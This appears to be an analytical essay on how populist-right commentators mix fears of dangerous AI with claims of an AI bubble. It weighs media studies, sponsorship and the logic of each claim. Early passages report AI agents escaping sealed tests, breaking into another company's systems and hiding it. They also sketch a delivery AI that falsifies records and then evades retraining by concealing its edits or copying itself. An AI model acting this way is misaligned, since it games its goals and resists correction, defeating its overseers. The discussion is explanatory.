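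This is part of the researchers' argument. If nobody writes down a system's goals, nobody can check that they are the right ones. But a bigger brain explains only greater ability, not bad motives. As evidence of bad motives, Allen described a test in which Mythos got out of a sealed environment and emailed an engineer. He took the email as a sign of an "internal drive" to escape. That would be true only if the testers had not asked the model to try, and Allen did not say whether they had.

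By September, Allen had left his post at *War Room* and had a more serious incident to cite. In Dallas, he called data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" who had "already broken out and invaded other companies". He was probably referring to an incident in July. *Sanders Moves to Ban the AI the Pentagon Buys* (Shalev, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed security test, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and concealed what they had done. This is good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain the systems they already have. Whether people could lose control permanently depends on why a machine would fight to keep its freedom.

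### Why a capable machine might resist correction

Neither Bannon nor Allen explained this in the Mythos broadcast, though it is the central step in the researchers' argument and does not depend on the existence of demons.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to manage its deliveries and rewards it whenever the records show no late orders. The company wants punctual deliveries, but these go together with clean records during training, so the system may learn to pursue clean records instead. Once it runs the whole operation, it finds that editing the records is easier than finding more drivers. The managers notice and decide to retrain it.

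If the managers leave the system alone, the records will show no late orders. If they retrain it, it will stop editing the records, which will then show perhaps 50 late orders a month. Retraining would therefore set back the system's current goal. A system capable enough to foresee and prevent retraining has a reason to do so, even if it doesn't hate the managers or fear death. It could, for example, hide its edits or copy itself to another computer.

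The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a system is unlikely to achieve a goal that someone has removed from it. Researchers can therefore expect a struggle over control without knowing which wrong goal a machine will have. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because a weak system cannot anticipate its own retraining, while a strong one might behave well in every test until people could no longer correct it. Testers could therefore learn less from a strong system's good behavior.

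The argument has weak points. A system might have no stable goal that it carries from one task to the next. Developers can reward systems for accepting correction, and they may learn to read a system's goals from its internal workings. Any one of these could be enough to prevent the struggle. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these efforts by developers to fail if companies build superintelligence with anything like present methods. The researcher Ajeya Cotra was less certain in 2022, concluding that unchecked development would probably lead to a "full-blown AI takeover", as Common Dreams reported. Amodei's 25 percent implies more optimism than either view. Much of the disagreement among people who take the danger seriously is about whether these remedies will work in time.

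### A villain and an insult to human dignity

Bannon gives the story a human villain. On the broadcast that Salon quoted, he called Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse and "the most irresponsible people", who wanted eternal life, money and power. (Allen told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally.)

The managers in the delivery example rewarded the wrong thing because it was easy to measure, not out of malice, and a company with the best motives could make the same mistake. Motives still matter to researchers, since a company in a hurry to make money will be less careful. Hinton has repeatedly argued that it is dangerous to rely on profit-driven corporations to regulate themselves. But greed worsens the technical problem without causing it, so replacing Altman with someone who had better motives would not solve it.

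Bannon's demon and the AI that the atheists Yudkowsky and Soares feared also differ in motive, although Stokes wrote that they were the same threat. A demon wants to do harm, whereas Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that it would destroy people because it had another use for their atoms.

*A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in The American Mind, a journal of the conservative Claremont Institute, comes closer to the researchers' view. It calls the problem of giving machines the right goals "original sin in silicon" and predicts that machines will inherit their makers' flaws. Researchers also predict flawed goals, but they blame an imprecise training method. The difference matters in practice because engineers can hope to improve a training method but not to cure original sin.

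The populists also add a concern for human dignity. Rachel Bovard told a conservative conference in 2025 that transhumanism was "an existential threat to human dignity". AI researchers normally use "existential" for threats that could cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Bovard welcomes AI as a tool but objects to it as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. A machine that obeyed every order could still be such a substitute, so her objection, like Bannon's charge of blasphemy, would remain even if engineers completely solved the problem of control.

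### Machines as rulers, owners as rulers and lost jobs

Two days after the Mythos broadcast, Bannon said that the exploitation of children was terrible, but that "the beating heart of the issue" was what the AI companies were creating and "who's got any type of control over it" (StationLM, *Episode 5289*, 2026). This could mean that the machines might escape or that the wrong people might own them.

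Populist commentators conflate three dangers: that machines will rule people, that the owners of AI companies will rule people through machines, and that machines will take people's jobs. Only the first requires superintelligence, because machines that ruled people against their will would have to outwit everyone who tried to stop them. Owners need only machines that work well and obey, and an employer can replace a clerk with a program that is good only at clerical work.

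| Passage | Speaker | Danger it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "gonna make all the decisions" | Bannon, quoting an industry leader | Machines ruling people |
| Its creators "don't have control of it" | Bannon on Mythos | A machine escaping control, the first step toward machines ruling people |
| "These immigrants are out of control" | Allen in Dallas | The same |
| "Are they gonna run the deal or are the American people" | Bannon to Stokes, on "tech bros" | Owners ruling people |
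| Citizens will not be "supplicants to the oligarchs" | Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly, quoted by Curi | Owners ruling people |
| "Subject to the decisions made by billionaires" | Allen in Dallas | Owners ruling people |
| AI is "coming to eat your lunch and drink your milkshake" | Bannon, introducing the Mythos segment | Most naturally, lost jobs |
| "The most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" | Bannon, quoted by The Standard | Any of the three |

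StationLM's *Episode 5206* (2026) credits Allen with saying of the war with Iran that the decision to kill often begins "with the AI making the decision and a human checking it". Commanders still hold the power, because they chose to use the system and can stop using it. That makes the remark harder to classify as an example of machines ruling people, although it sounds like one. The immediate danger is that a hurried officer will approve whatever the machine proposes, which could happen even with a fairly simple machine.

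If AI takes people's jobs, its owners could also come to rule them. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. According to Blaze Media, he has also argued that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Workers can strike and governments need their taxes, but an owner whose machines do all the work can ignore them. This argument supports Bannon's fear of oligarchs better than any he has made himself, although Bannon counts Amodei among his horsemen.

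However, the fear of oligarchs is hard to reconcile with the warning that machines could come to rule people. Altman and Musk could rule through a superintelligence only if it obeyed them. If nobody could control it, it would rule them along with everyone else. The two fears also call for different remedies. Bannon has urged Trump to nationalize Musk's company SpaceX, according to Salon. Nationalizing an AI company would take its machines away from a billionaire, but the government would then own a superintelligence it did not know how to control.

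## How the same outlets come to publish both messages

Bannon fears both the machines and their owners, but *War Room* also promotes people who think the machines he fears are impossible. In episode 4870, on October 22, 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged a ban on superintelligence. Bannon then read an advertisement for gold and promoted James Rickards, who had written that superintelligence will never arrive.

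An outlet may publish both messages because its authors disagree or because its advertisers profit from one of them. A host may care more about whom he attacks than about what he accuses them of, or he may be following the news. Episode 4870, Blaze Media's output and a monologue by Tucker Carlson give some evidence about each explanation.

### A ban, an advertisement and a newsletter

On the day Tegmark appeared as Bannon's guest, Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported that Bannon and Glenn Beck had signed a statement against developing superintelligence. They wanted a ban until the public demanded the technology and science had found a safe way to build it. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the statement, so Bannon had signed on to the policy his guest was recommending. Signing the statement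 implies that superintelligence might be built, because nobody would need to ban an impossible machine.

Rickards had denied this months earlier. The blog Straight Line Logic reprinted the opening of Rickards's essay on July 6, under a note complaining that "a lot of money is riding on pure hype". Bannon could have known about the essay when he promoted its author, but a host can recommend a financial writer without having read everything he has published. The contradiction is between what Tegmark said on *War Room* and what Rickards had written for another publication. (An automatic transcript of the episode swaps the names of Tegmark and Joe Allen, so anyone who wants to quote either man should check the recording.)

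Rickards is also a guest on the show. In February 2026 he told Bannon's audience that the White House did not understand why people were worried about the cost of living, because it did not see that "80% of the population is being left behind". He added that he had voted for Trump six times, counting primaries, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon guest says the Trump administration does not understand affordability concerns* (2026). StationLM's machine-made summary of an episode about the war with Iran lists both Rickards and his newsletter, *Strategic Intelligence*. In these appearances Bannon treated him as an authority on money and politics, and someone can trust him on those subjects while thinking he is wrong about computers.

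Rickards also warned in *MoneyGPT* that AI could cause bank runs "at lightning speed" as selling led to more selling. If several large funds used similar programs, each set to sell when prices fell by 5 percent, one fund's sale could push prices down that far and set off the next program, whose sale would set off another. Together the programs would cause a crash, even though each did what its owner wanted. Rickards thought AI made nuclear war more likely too, because a machine has no empathy or instinct that might hold it back.

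Rickards and Tegmark therefore agree that AI could lead to disaster. Rickards fears that people will rely on machines that lack common sense, while Tegmark fears machines that are cleverer than people. They do disagree about superintelligence, but less than the headline of Rickards's essay suggests.

### Disagreement at Blaze Media

Beck, whose production company owns Blaze Media, interviewed Tegmark too. Blaze Media's write-up, *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025), called superintelligence hypothetical but said "we're inching closer every day". Beck told Tegmark that Sam Altman "believes he's creating God". According to the write-up, Beck had been giving such warnings for years.

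Other contributors at Beck's company did not adopt his position. Daniel Horowitz's column on the AI bubble is compatible with Beck's warning, since it was about money. Horowitz's interview with Gary Marcus, who belittled language models, is harder to reconcile with the statement that superintelligence was getting closer every day. The clearest conflict is with Jon Stokes, a writer for the company's magazine, who does not expect anyone to build the kind of machine that Beck signed a call to ban.

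A good explanation for the two messages is that each outlet publishes many authors under one brand. Each contributor has been fairly consistent. Horowitz repeated his case against the AI boom in columns and podcasts over several months, and Beck had long been alarmed about AI. Blaze Media published such a disagreement openly in Stokes's interview with Bannon.

The editors' reasons for publishing both messages are less clear. They may value argument, not care much about AI, or have found that articles calling AI a bubble and articles calling it demonic both attract readers. All three explanations would produce the same articles. Beck's ownership shows only that contributors don't have to share the owner's opinion.

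Bannon cannot use this defense as easily for *War Room*, because he decides what the show supports. When he promotes Rickards after hearing Tegmark, he vouches for both.

### Carlson on data centers and Hinton

On May 14, 2026, Tucker Carlson expressed both doubt and alarm about AI. In a monologue, he questioned what data centers are for and called the idea that machines would enslave people "a little crackpot". He then presented Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI as terrifying.

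Carlson called the idea of enslavement crackpot before he described Hinton's warning about it. He may have contradicted himself, but the order of his remarks suggests he was giving his audience a reason to take the idea seriously. Speakers often admit that an idea sounds mad before they name a respectable person who believes it, and Hinton has a Nobel Prize. If Carlson had described the warning first and then called the idea crackpot, he would have been dismissing it.

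His doubts about data centers are also ambiguous. He could have meant that nobody needs them, which would be a form of Horowitz's claim about demand, but he could equally have meant that their owners have a purpose they are not admitting. The two suspicions conflict, because data centers with a secret purpose must be valuable to somebody rather than a waste of money. Neither is a claim that AI shares are overpriced or that AI does not work.

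Carlson's monologue is therefore weaker evidence of a double message than episode 4870 or Blaze Media's output. It combines suspicion of the industry with fear of its product, and many people who are suspicious of an industry also fear what it makes. But disagreement among authors, which explains Blaze Media's output, cannot explain the monologue, because Carlson is the only speaker.

### Advertisers who gain from fear of a crash

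Conservative hosts were promoting gold well before people worried about an AI bubble. Axios' *Conservative media's gold diggers* (2021) reported that the dealer Birch Gold sponsored the shows of Bannon, Ben Shapiro and several other conservatives. Birch's "precious metals specialist", Phillip Patrick, was also a guest on both men's shows. Bannon interviewed Patrick in July 2021, shortly after airing a recorded advertisement in which he told listeners that they "must have precious metals". They discussed the federal debt limit and the possible collapse of the dollar, and Bannon recommended "crypto and precious metals" as safe havens.

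The dealer earns its margin when a worried listener buys gold, whether or not the crash follows. Peter Schiff, a gold seller and another frequent guest on cable news, told a House committee in 2011 that he was "in the economic and financial gloom-and-doom business".

Rickards's publisher has a similar interest in the fear of an AI crash. In an August 2026 GlobeNewswire press release, *You Don't Have to Own a Single AI Stock to Get Hurt*, Rickards argued that people who had never bought AI shares were still exposed to them through pension funds and retirement accounts. This is a fair point, since funds that track the whole market are heavily invested in the largest technology companies. But he exaggerated when he said that after the dot-com crash "the entire market crashed and didn't recover for 15 years". The technology-heavy Nasdaq index took that long, while the broader S&P 500 was back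 at its old peak in 2007. The release ended with an invitation to a free presentation on how to protect one's savings and "potentially profit if the bubble bursts".

Such promotions help to explain episode 4870, since one of them brought Rickards's name to the audience. It is much harder to show that advertisers shaped Bannon's own opinions about AI, because a gold dealer benefits when listeners expect a crash of any kind. Birch Gold was sponsoring him in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and relied then on fears of inflation. In April 2026 it was still the show's main sponsor, according to StationLM's *Bannon's War Room*, and still sold gold as protection against the decline of the dollar.

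Shapiro's case also counts against explaining commentators' views on AI by their sponsors alone. Birch Gold sponsored both his show and Bannon's, but The Daily Wire, the company Shapiro co-founded, published the attack on "AI hysteria", while Bannon signed a call to ban superintelligence and denounced Shapiro at a conference in December 2025. The list of sponsors dates from 2021, so the two men may not have shared one when they took these positions. Still, the sponsorship did not give them a common view of AI, and it is hard to see why a gold dealer would want it to, since gold would not protect its owner from a lethal AI.

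The influence could also run the other way, since a dealer would look for hosts who already distrust the dollar. Bannon told Axios that monetary policy was central to his political agenda, and that he relied on Patrick because "the audience loves him". If so, host and sponsor may both have been responding to what listeners already wanted. The commercial incentive exists, but its effect on Bannon's view of AI is a guess without a comparison of what he said about the economy before and after each sponsor signed up.

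### One target and several charges

Bannon has blamed technology executives for both dangers, warning in October 2025 that they would build a superintelligence and in November that they would wreck the economy. On November 6, two weeks after Tegmark's appearance, he complained on *War Room* about "a new aristocracy for MAGA", meaning the technology executives who had joined Trump's movement. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025) quotes him in the same broadcast calling the country's economic bet on these "boy geniuses" a "storm warning".

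This pattern suggests that Bannon starts with an enemy and then uses whatever accusation is available. His quarrel with the executives is partly about who should lead the right, and it would continue even if any particular prediction about AI failed. The same explanation would fit Carlson, who distrusted the people building data centers before he reached Hinton.

A person can make several charges against the same company because several are true. If a builder overcharges for an apartment block and also leaves out the fire exits, tenants can complain about the price one week and the exits the next without being inconsistent. Bannon's two accusations even support each other, since incompetence outside a narrow field is a strong reason not to put someone in charge of a dangerous machine.

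In two cases, commentators responded to an AI company's statements by believing the version that made the company look worse. When OpenAI's leaders denied that they wanted a federal backstop for data centers, Horowitz did not believe them. When Anthropic announced that Mythos was extraordinarily good at breaking into software, Bannon and Allen accepted the claim and made it more alarming.

It is reasonable to trust admissions more than denials, because people seldom invent facts that harm them. This reasoning applies to Sarah Friar's remark about a backstop, which embarrassed OpenAI. It applies less well to the Mythos announcement, because a company that sells AI can gain from a reputation for having built something formidable. Bannon was not suspicious of that announcement, though a critic who thinks AI executives are salesmen ought to have been.

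But this example compares Bannon with Horowitz, and the two may have different habits of judgment. A convincing case would show one commentator rejecting a charge against a friend and accepting the same charge against Altman on the same evidence. Until someone finds such a case, the idea that Bannon has a fixed villain remains a plausible conjecture about his motives.

### The news of the week

*War Room* airs for 22 hours a week. Its April 8, 2026, episode, in which Allen described Mythos, also covered a fragile ceasefire in Iran and a NATO meeting at the White House. Mike Lindell, the founder of the bedding company MyPillow, offered the audience discounts, according to StationLM's summary. AI was one of many subjects, and the producers had good reason to cover it when there was news about it.

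The dates of the best-known broadcasts and columns fit this explanation.

| Date | What had just happened | Which message followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2025 | Publication of the statement against superintelligence | Tegmark urges a ban on *War Room* |
| November 6, 2025 | Friar's remark about a federal backstop | Bannon attacks the economy's bet on AI |
| Mid-November 2025 | The same remark and the denials that followed | Horowitz predicts a crash and a bailout |
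| April 8, 2026 | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos | Bannon and Allen warn of a machine that taught itself to hack |

Commentators talked about a bubble in response to financial news and about danger in response to news about powerful models. A host who comments on both will eventually deliver both messages, without planning to and perhaps without noticing.

Four examples are too few to measure how often this happens, and memorable broadcasts are more likely than others to have followed a large event. A proper test would list every AI segment over a year or so and check how many had a recent cause in the news. The timing also explains only part of what Bannon said. Friar's remark gave him a reason to talk about AI on November 6, but he chose to call the industry's leaders incompetent when he could have argued that the industry was too important to fail.

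The news also doesn't explain why some commentators keep returning to one theme. Horowitz was still attacking the AI boom in March 2026, four months after Friar's remark, and Rickards's essay was months old when Bannon promoted him. The effect of the news is clearest on *War Room*, where one host has to respond to events every day.

### What studies of news coverage have counted

These cases involve a few famous people. Researchers have also sorted thousands of articles about AI by the outlet's politics to look for patterns.

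*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 7,893 articles published by 69 American news sites between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers collected articles using 40 search terms related to AI, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those that described harm. The model summarized each harm in a sentence and assigned it to one of seven categories. When the researchers compared its choices with their own on 300 examples, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false ones. They took each site's political leaning from the independent website Media Bias Fact Check.

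A sister study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used similar methods on 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries. It had a separate category for existential risk, which covered human extinction and loss of control over AI.

| Subject of the articles | Sample | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | United States | 36.2% | 43.1% |
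| Discrimination and toxic content | United States | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | United States | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | United States | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| Existential risk | 27 countries | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Environmental harm | 27 countries | 2.4% | 0.7% |

Many of the articles behind the right's high figures for malicious use and discrimination complained that governments or companies were making AI "woke", or that chatbots favored left-wing newspapers. The figures are therefore not evidence that right-leaning outlets were full of stories about killer robots. Under the same headings, left-leaning outlets worried about far-right propaganda and mortgage programs that turned down applicants of color.

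In the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", American outlets on the left focused on AI's shortcomings, such as ChatGPT's lack of "a real moral compass", while those on the right focused on AI that might "annihilate" humanity or escape its control. Allaham and colleagues illustrated this difference with quotations but did not count the articles on each side. If those quotations are typical, right-leaning outlets in those years were more drawn to the idea that AI is too powerful, and left-leaning ones to the idea that it is not good enough.

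The 27-country figures show a small gap in the same direction, with about 91 of every thousand articles on the right mentioning existential risk, compared with 68 on the left. GPT-4o was also less reliable at this larger sorting task, scoring only 0.60 across all categories. Allaham and colleagues kept the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that human readers had found. In some of those, more than a third of the articles' labels still differed from the human ones, although the researchers judged many of the differences reasonable. About 15 percent of the labels they checked were plainly wrong. Such errors could account for some of the gap if the model made them more often with one side's articles. The second study is not an independent check on the first, because the same three researchers used the same search tool and covered the same period in both.

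Both studies count topics, so they can't show whether individual authors contradict themselves. If an outlet publishes ten articles about extinction and ten about AI's incompetence, the totals are the same whether one author wrote all twenty or two authors each covered one topic. In the American study, both kinds of article would fall into the same category, "safety, failures and limitations", which includes both a chatbot that makes mistakes and a machine that ends civilization. None of the reported categories is about overpriced shares.

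The samples also represent the populist right poorly. They contain only free written articles, so they exclude spoken programs such as *War Room*. For the 27-country study, the researchers dropped sites that Media Bias Fact Check rated as questionable or conspiratorial, which may have removed some populist outlets. Only 5.8 percent of the American articles, or about 460, came from outlets rated as right-leaning rather than center-right. Talk of an AI bubble was also much less common when the collection ended, a year before Friar's remark.

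The division between left and right isn't fixed either. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study of British news in which right-leaning outlets emphasized investment, automation and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasized bias and privacy. A later study of headlines about ChatGPT found no strong division.

### The same mixture on the left

Tegmark has taken his warning to the left as well. In July 2026 he argued on Democracy Now!, a left-wing news program, that humans don't end up in cages because the smarter species tends to dominate. *War Room* and Beck had given conservatives essentially the same argument. It has an obvious gap, because people are designing AI and can try to make it obedient, while animals had no part in designing the humans who caged them. Tegmark also cited a letter in which researchers from competing AI companies asked for at least some way to slow down.

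Other critics on the left are unimpressed by the technology. Bateman and Merchant (2026) discussed AI in the workplace on *The World Unpacked*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast. Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. He saw their stories as part of an old struggle in which bosses use new machines as leverage against workers, not as a technological revolution. This leverage can work even when the machine is mediocre. A publisher who tells illustrators that AI could replace them may get them to accept lower fees, even if its readers would dislike the AI's pictures.

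Merchant can therefore hold that AI is both overrated and harmful without contradicting himself, much as Rickards can. Merchant and Tegmark still disagree about what is happening, so someone who followed both would hear from Tegmark that AI is a new species and from Merchant that it is an old management trick.

Both messages also come from left-wing politicians. Elizabeth Warren has warned that taxpayers might have to rescue OpenAI, and Bernie Sanders wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. Together, their positions resemble the mixture in Blaze Media's coverage. Finding out whether this mixture is more common on the populist right would require a count by outlet and author.

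Gold sponsorship looks more distinctive of conservative media. Axios described gold advertisements as a staple of cable news and talk radio, and the sponsored hosts it named were all conservatives. But Warren came to fear an AI bailout without gold sponsors, so commentators on the right could have done so without their sponsors' influence.

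## Which of the claims can be true together

A commentator's two claims could both be true, even if sponsors, rivalries or the week's news explain why the commentator makes them. Two claims are compatible if both could be true in the same course of events. The table compares the danger claim, that people could build AI more capable than themselves and lose control of it, with each of the other four claims.

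| Claim | Can it be true along with the danger claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price: AI shares cost too much | Yes | A small chance of superintelligence can justify fear without justifying the share price |
| Demand: few would want AI without subsidy or pressure | Yes | Building a dangerous machine takes money, which need not come from customers |
| Capability, weak form: AI cannot yet do what its makers say | Yes | The danger would come from later systems |
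| Capability, strong form: superintelligence will never exist | No, with a small exception | Nobody can lose control of a machine that never exists |
| Scare, about motives: people who warn of danger gain by it | Yes | People can profit from a true warning |
| Scare, about truth: the danger is a hoax | No | This simply denies the danger claim |

The compatible claims could all be true at once. For example, investors could pay too much for an AI company whose customers cover only half of what its service costs. Its present model could make elementary mistakes while its chief executive exaggerates the danger of the next one to impress investors. Ten years later, a rival's model could escape human control. A commentator who made all these claims would not be contradicting himself, though he may be wrong about some of them. The growth in AI companies' revenue, for instance, counts against the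 claim about customers.

### Overpriced and dangerous

On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Jon Bateman asked whether people who believe in an AI bubble also have to believe "that the tech sucks". They don't, because a share price reflects what investors expect across several possible futures.

Suppose a firm will be worth $10 trillion if superintelligence arrives and $0.5 trillion if it doesn't, and the chance of arrival is 10 percent. The firm's expected value is 10 percent of $10 trillion plus 90 percent of $0.5 trillion, or $1.45 trillion. If the market price is $3 trillion, the firm is priced at a little more than twice its expected value, and an investor should sell. But a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence is still a very good reason to ask whether anyone could control it.

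The result depends heavily on the 10 percent.

| Chance of superintelligence | What the firm is worth | At a market price of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About $0.6 trillion | Five times too expensive |
| 10% | $1.45 trillion | More than twice too expensive |
| 26% | About $3 trillion | Fairly priced |
| 50% | $5.25 trillion | Cheap |

AI shares can be overpriced even if AI threatens humanity, but the more confident people are that superintelligence is coming, the less reason they have to call the shares overpriced. Bannon quotes a forecast that AI will make all the decisions within ten years, so he seems to have little reason to predict a crash.

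He can still hold both claims, because the calculation assumes that shareholders collect the $10 trillion. Suppose that in half the cases where superintelligence arrives, it escapes control and the shares become worthless. The firm is then worth 5 percent of $10 trillion plus 90 percent of $0.5 trillion, or $0.95 trillion. Shareholders would lose in a similar way if a government nationalized the firm without full compensation as soon as it became valuable. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive and turn out badly should think that AI shares are overpriced.

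Nobody can measure the 10 percent, so both the price and the danger are hard to argue about. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coined the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and undefined that they are nearly impossible to check now. He was writing about promises that attract investors, but a warning about a machine that may be decades away is just as hard to check.

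Investors can also be right about a technology and still lose their money because it pays off too late. If a company borrows $10 billion that it must repay in 2029, and its data centers only start earning enough in 2032, it goes bankrupt even though its forecast for the technology was correct. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, made this point about real data centers, many of which depend on loans that mature within the next few years. He thinks a crash is likely even if AI proves transformative in the long run. The economist Mark Zandi warned in a post, reported by Fortune (2025), that technology companies were issuing more bonds than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation.

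Earlier bubbles financed technologies that lasted. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, investors bid up the shares of companies that had barely begun to lay track. The shares then lost roughly two-thirds of their value, but the investors' money had paid for thousands of miles of line that Britain kept. When the dot-com bubble burst, the Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, but the number of people using the internet kept rising. The programmer Willison (2024) posted a comparison between OpenAI and Netscape, whose browser introduced many people to the web in the 1990s. Investors had bought Netscape as a bet on the internet, and it turned out to be a poor investment even though the internet succeeded.

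One weakness of the comparison is that railway track lasts for decades, while AI chips become outdated within several years. A crash would leave less behind this time, mostly buildings, power connections and trained engineers.

A crash would also leave less money for building superintelligence, so people who predict one are to some extent predicting a delay. The length of the delay would depend on who took over the equipment. The policy paper *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud and continue AI research for public purposes. Private buyers could also acquire the data centers cheaply. One reason David Sacks gave for ruling out a federal bailout in November 2025 was that "if one fails, others will take its place", according to Tangermann in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. Sacks meant this to reassure taxpayers,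 but it is less reassuring to people who hope a crash will stop AI development.

### "Not yet", "never" and "hoax"

Gary Marcus, who belittled language models on Horowitz's podcast, also worries about superintelligence. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he called it "laughable" to suggest that AI could already do everything the best human experts can. By his count, it had passed at most two of ten tests he had set in a bet. But he accepted that superintelligence could arrive someday, "most likely not this decade", and wanted far more serious work on AI safety before then. These views are compatible, because a company that can't make a chatbot reliable gives people little reason to trust it with something stronger.

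Rickards's claim that superintelligence will never arrive and Bannon's warning about it cannot both be true. But people who only doubt that it will arrive don't have to reject the warning. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, whose title sounds like Rickards's, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote of superintelligent machines that "we don't even know if they're possible". Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent can call superintelligence unlikely and still want precautions against it.

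Welborn's (2026) headline on the conservative blog Hot Air, *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, could mean that superintelligence does not exist today or that it never will. Bannon would agree with the first claim, so the headline contradicts him only if it means the second.

Even if Rickards is right that superintelligence will never arrive, that does not entirely rule out a loss of control, so he could still be wrong to feel safe. A machine that was far better than people at hacking and persuasion, but bad at writing novels or raising children, would not count as a superintelligence and might still escape control.

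The scare claim splits in a similar way. In September 2026, President Trump spoke by phone to an audience at an event with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump called AI "bigger than the internet" and fears of robots a "hoax" (Chen, 2026, *Trump tells Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI is 'bigger than the internet'*). A hoax is false as well as insincere, so Trump and Bannon cannot both be right.

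Many other critics attack only the motives of the people who warn about AI. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" that makes AI executives look indispensable. He added that his case for democratic control of AI did not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Jon Stokes similarly argued in his Blaze Media article that when Dario Amodei says AI could replace human workers, he is also telling Anthropic's investors that their potential market is all the labor in the world. Stokes did credit Amodei with acknowledging the problem. Amodei has said that people who dismiss his warnings as hype should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?"

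Critics often judge whether a claim is true by the motives of the people making it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described a social media campaign in September 2026 against people who warn about AI. Its participants traced the money behind AI safety groups and concluded that the groups' concerns had no basis. Johnston agreed that well-funded groups deserve suspicion, but found that industry insiders with motives of their own were promoting the campaign. A financial motive can't be enough to refute an argument, because here it would refute both sides.

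An executive's motive for warning about AI can make the warning useless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, then hears a warning from an executive who would give it whether or not it was true. The warning is no evidence either way, so the listener should stay at 10 percent. Now suppose the listener instead hears from a researcher with nothing to gain, who would give the warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such situations, the danger is real in 10, and the researcher warns in 8 of those. It is not real in the other 90, and the researcher warns in 18 of those. The danger is therefore real in 8 of the 26 situations where the researcher warns, so the listener should move from 10 percent to about 31 percent.

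This is why it matters whether people with nothing to gain share the executives' worry, though such people can still mislead themselves. In 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traced much of the alarm to an online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that had obsessed over AI for years. The article treated this as a reason for skepticism but added that it "does not make them wrong".

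### Stokes's objection about electricity

Stokes thought the critics had contradicted themselves on a point unrelated to superintelligence. "You can't have it both ways," he wrote in Blaze Media, arguing that either AI is "a fake bubble that nobody wants" or it will consume all the country's electricity because everyone is using it.

It is fair to criticize Horowitz, who argued in a single column for Blaze Media both that the data centers had never been viable in a free market and that they were driving up the cost of electricity and water nationwide.

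Stokes was sure that the demand for AI was real. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and the AI servers his own company relied on were always overloaded. He expected more efficient chips to increase total electricity use, because AI companies would cut their prices and people would use AI more. But his figures for current use were modest. American data centers used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, a little over 4 percent of the national total, and he put AI's share of that at about a fifth, which makes AI responsible for roughly 0.8 percent of the country's electricity. He also cited a projection that data centers would use 426 terawatt-hours by 2030. That is about a tenth of what the country uses now, so anyone who talks of AI using "all our electricity" is exaggerating.

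One reply is that companies are building capacity ahead of demand. But a utility has to build power plants and lines before a data center opens, and somebody has to pay for them even if the customers never come. Suppose a utility needs to recover $100 million a year for equipment it built for one data center, and the data center's owner goes bankrupt. If a million households have to cover that amount, each pays an extra $100 a year for a data center that nobody is using. Horowitz's complaint about bills still holds in this case, although regulators can prevent the increase by making the owner pay in advance.

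The reply supports the claim about consumption less well, because an empty data center uses hardly any electricity. The main exception is training, since a company can use a lot of electricity to train a model that nobody ends up buying. But it can't keep doing that for years unless investors expect its models to sell eventually.

A better reply is that the use is subsidized. People use far more of a service when it is free or cheap than they would at full cost, and the electricity they use is real. If 100 people use a chatbot for free and only 10 would pay what it costs to run, the servers are busy but the business can't cover its costs. The overloaded servers that Stokes offered as evidence show that people want AI at today's prices, but not what they would pay if investors stopped covering the losses.

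To use this reply, though, critics have to replace "nobody wants it" with "few would pay what it costs". This is close to what Horowitz wrote, since he was complaining about subsidies and cheap credit. If subsidies keep the servers busy, a crash that ends the subsidies will leave the servers idle, and the forecasts for 2030 will turn out far too high. A critic can therefore consistently say that a bubble is raising electricity bills now, but it is much harder to predict both that the bubble will burst next year and that AI will use up the grid's power by the end of the decade.

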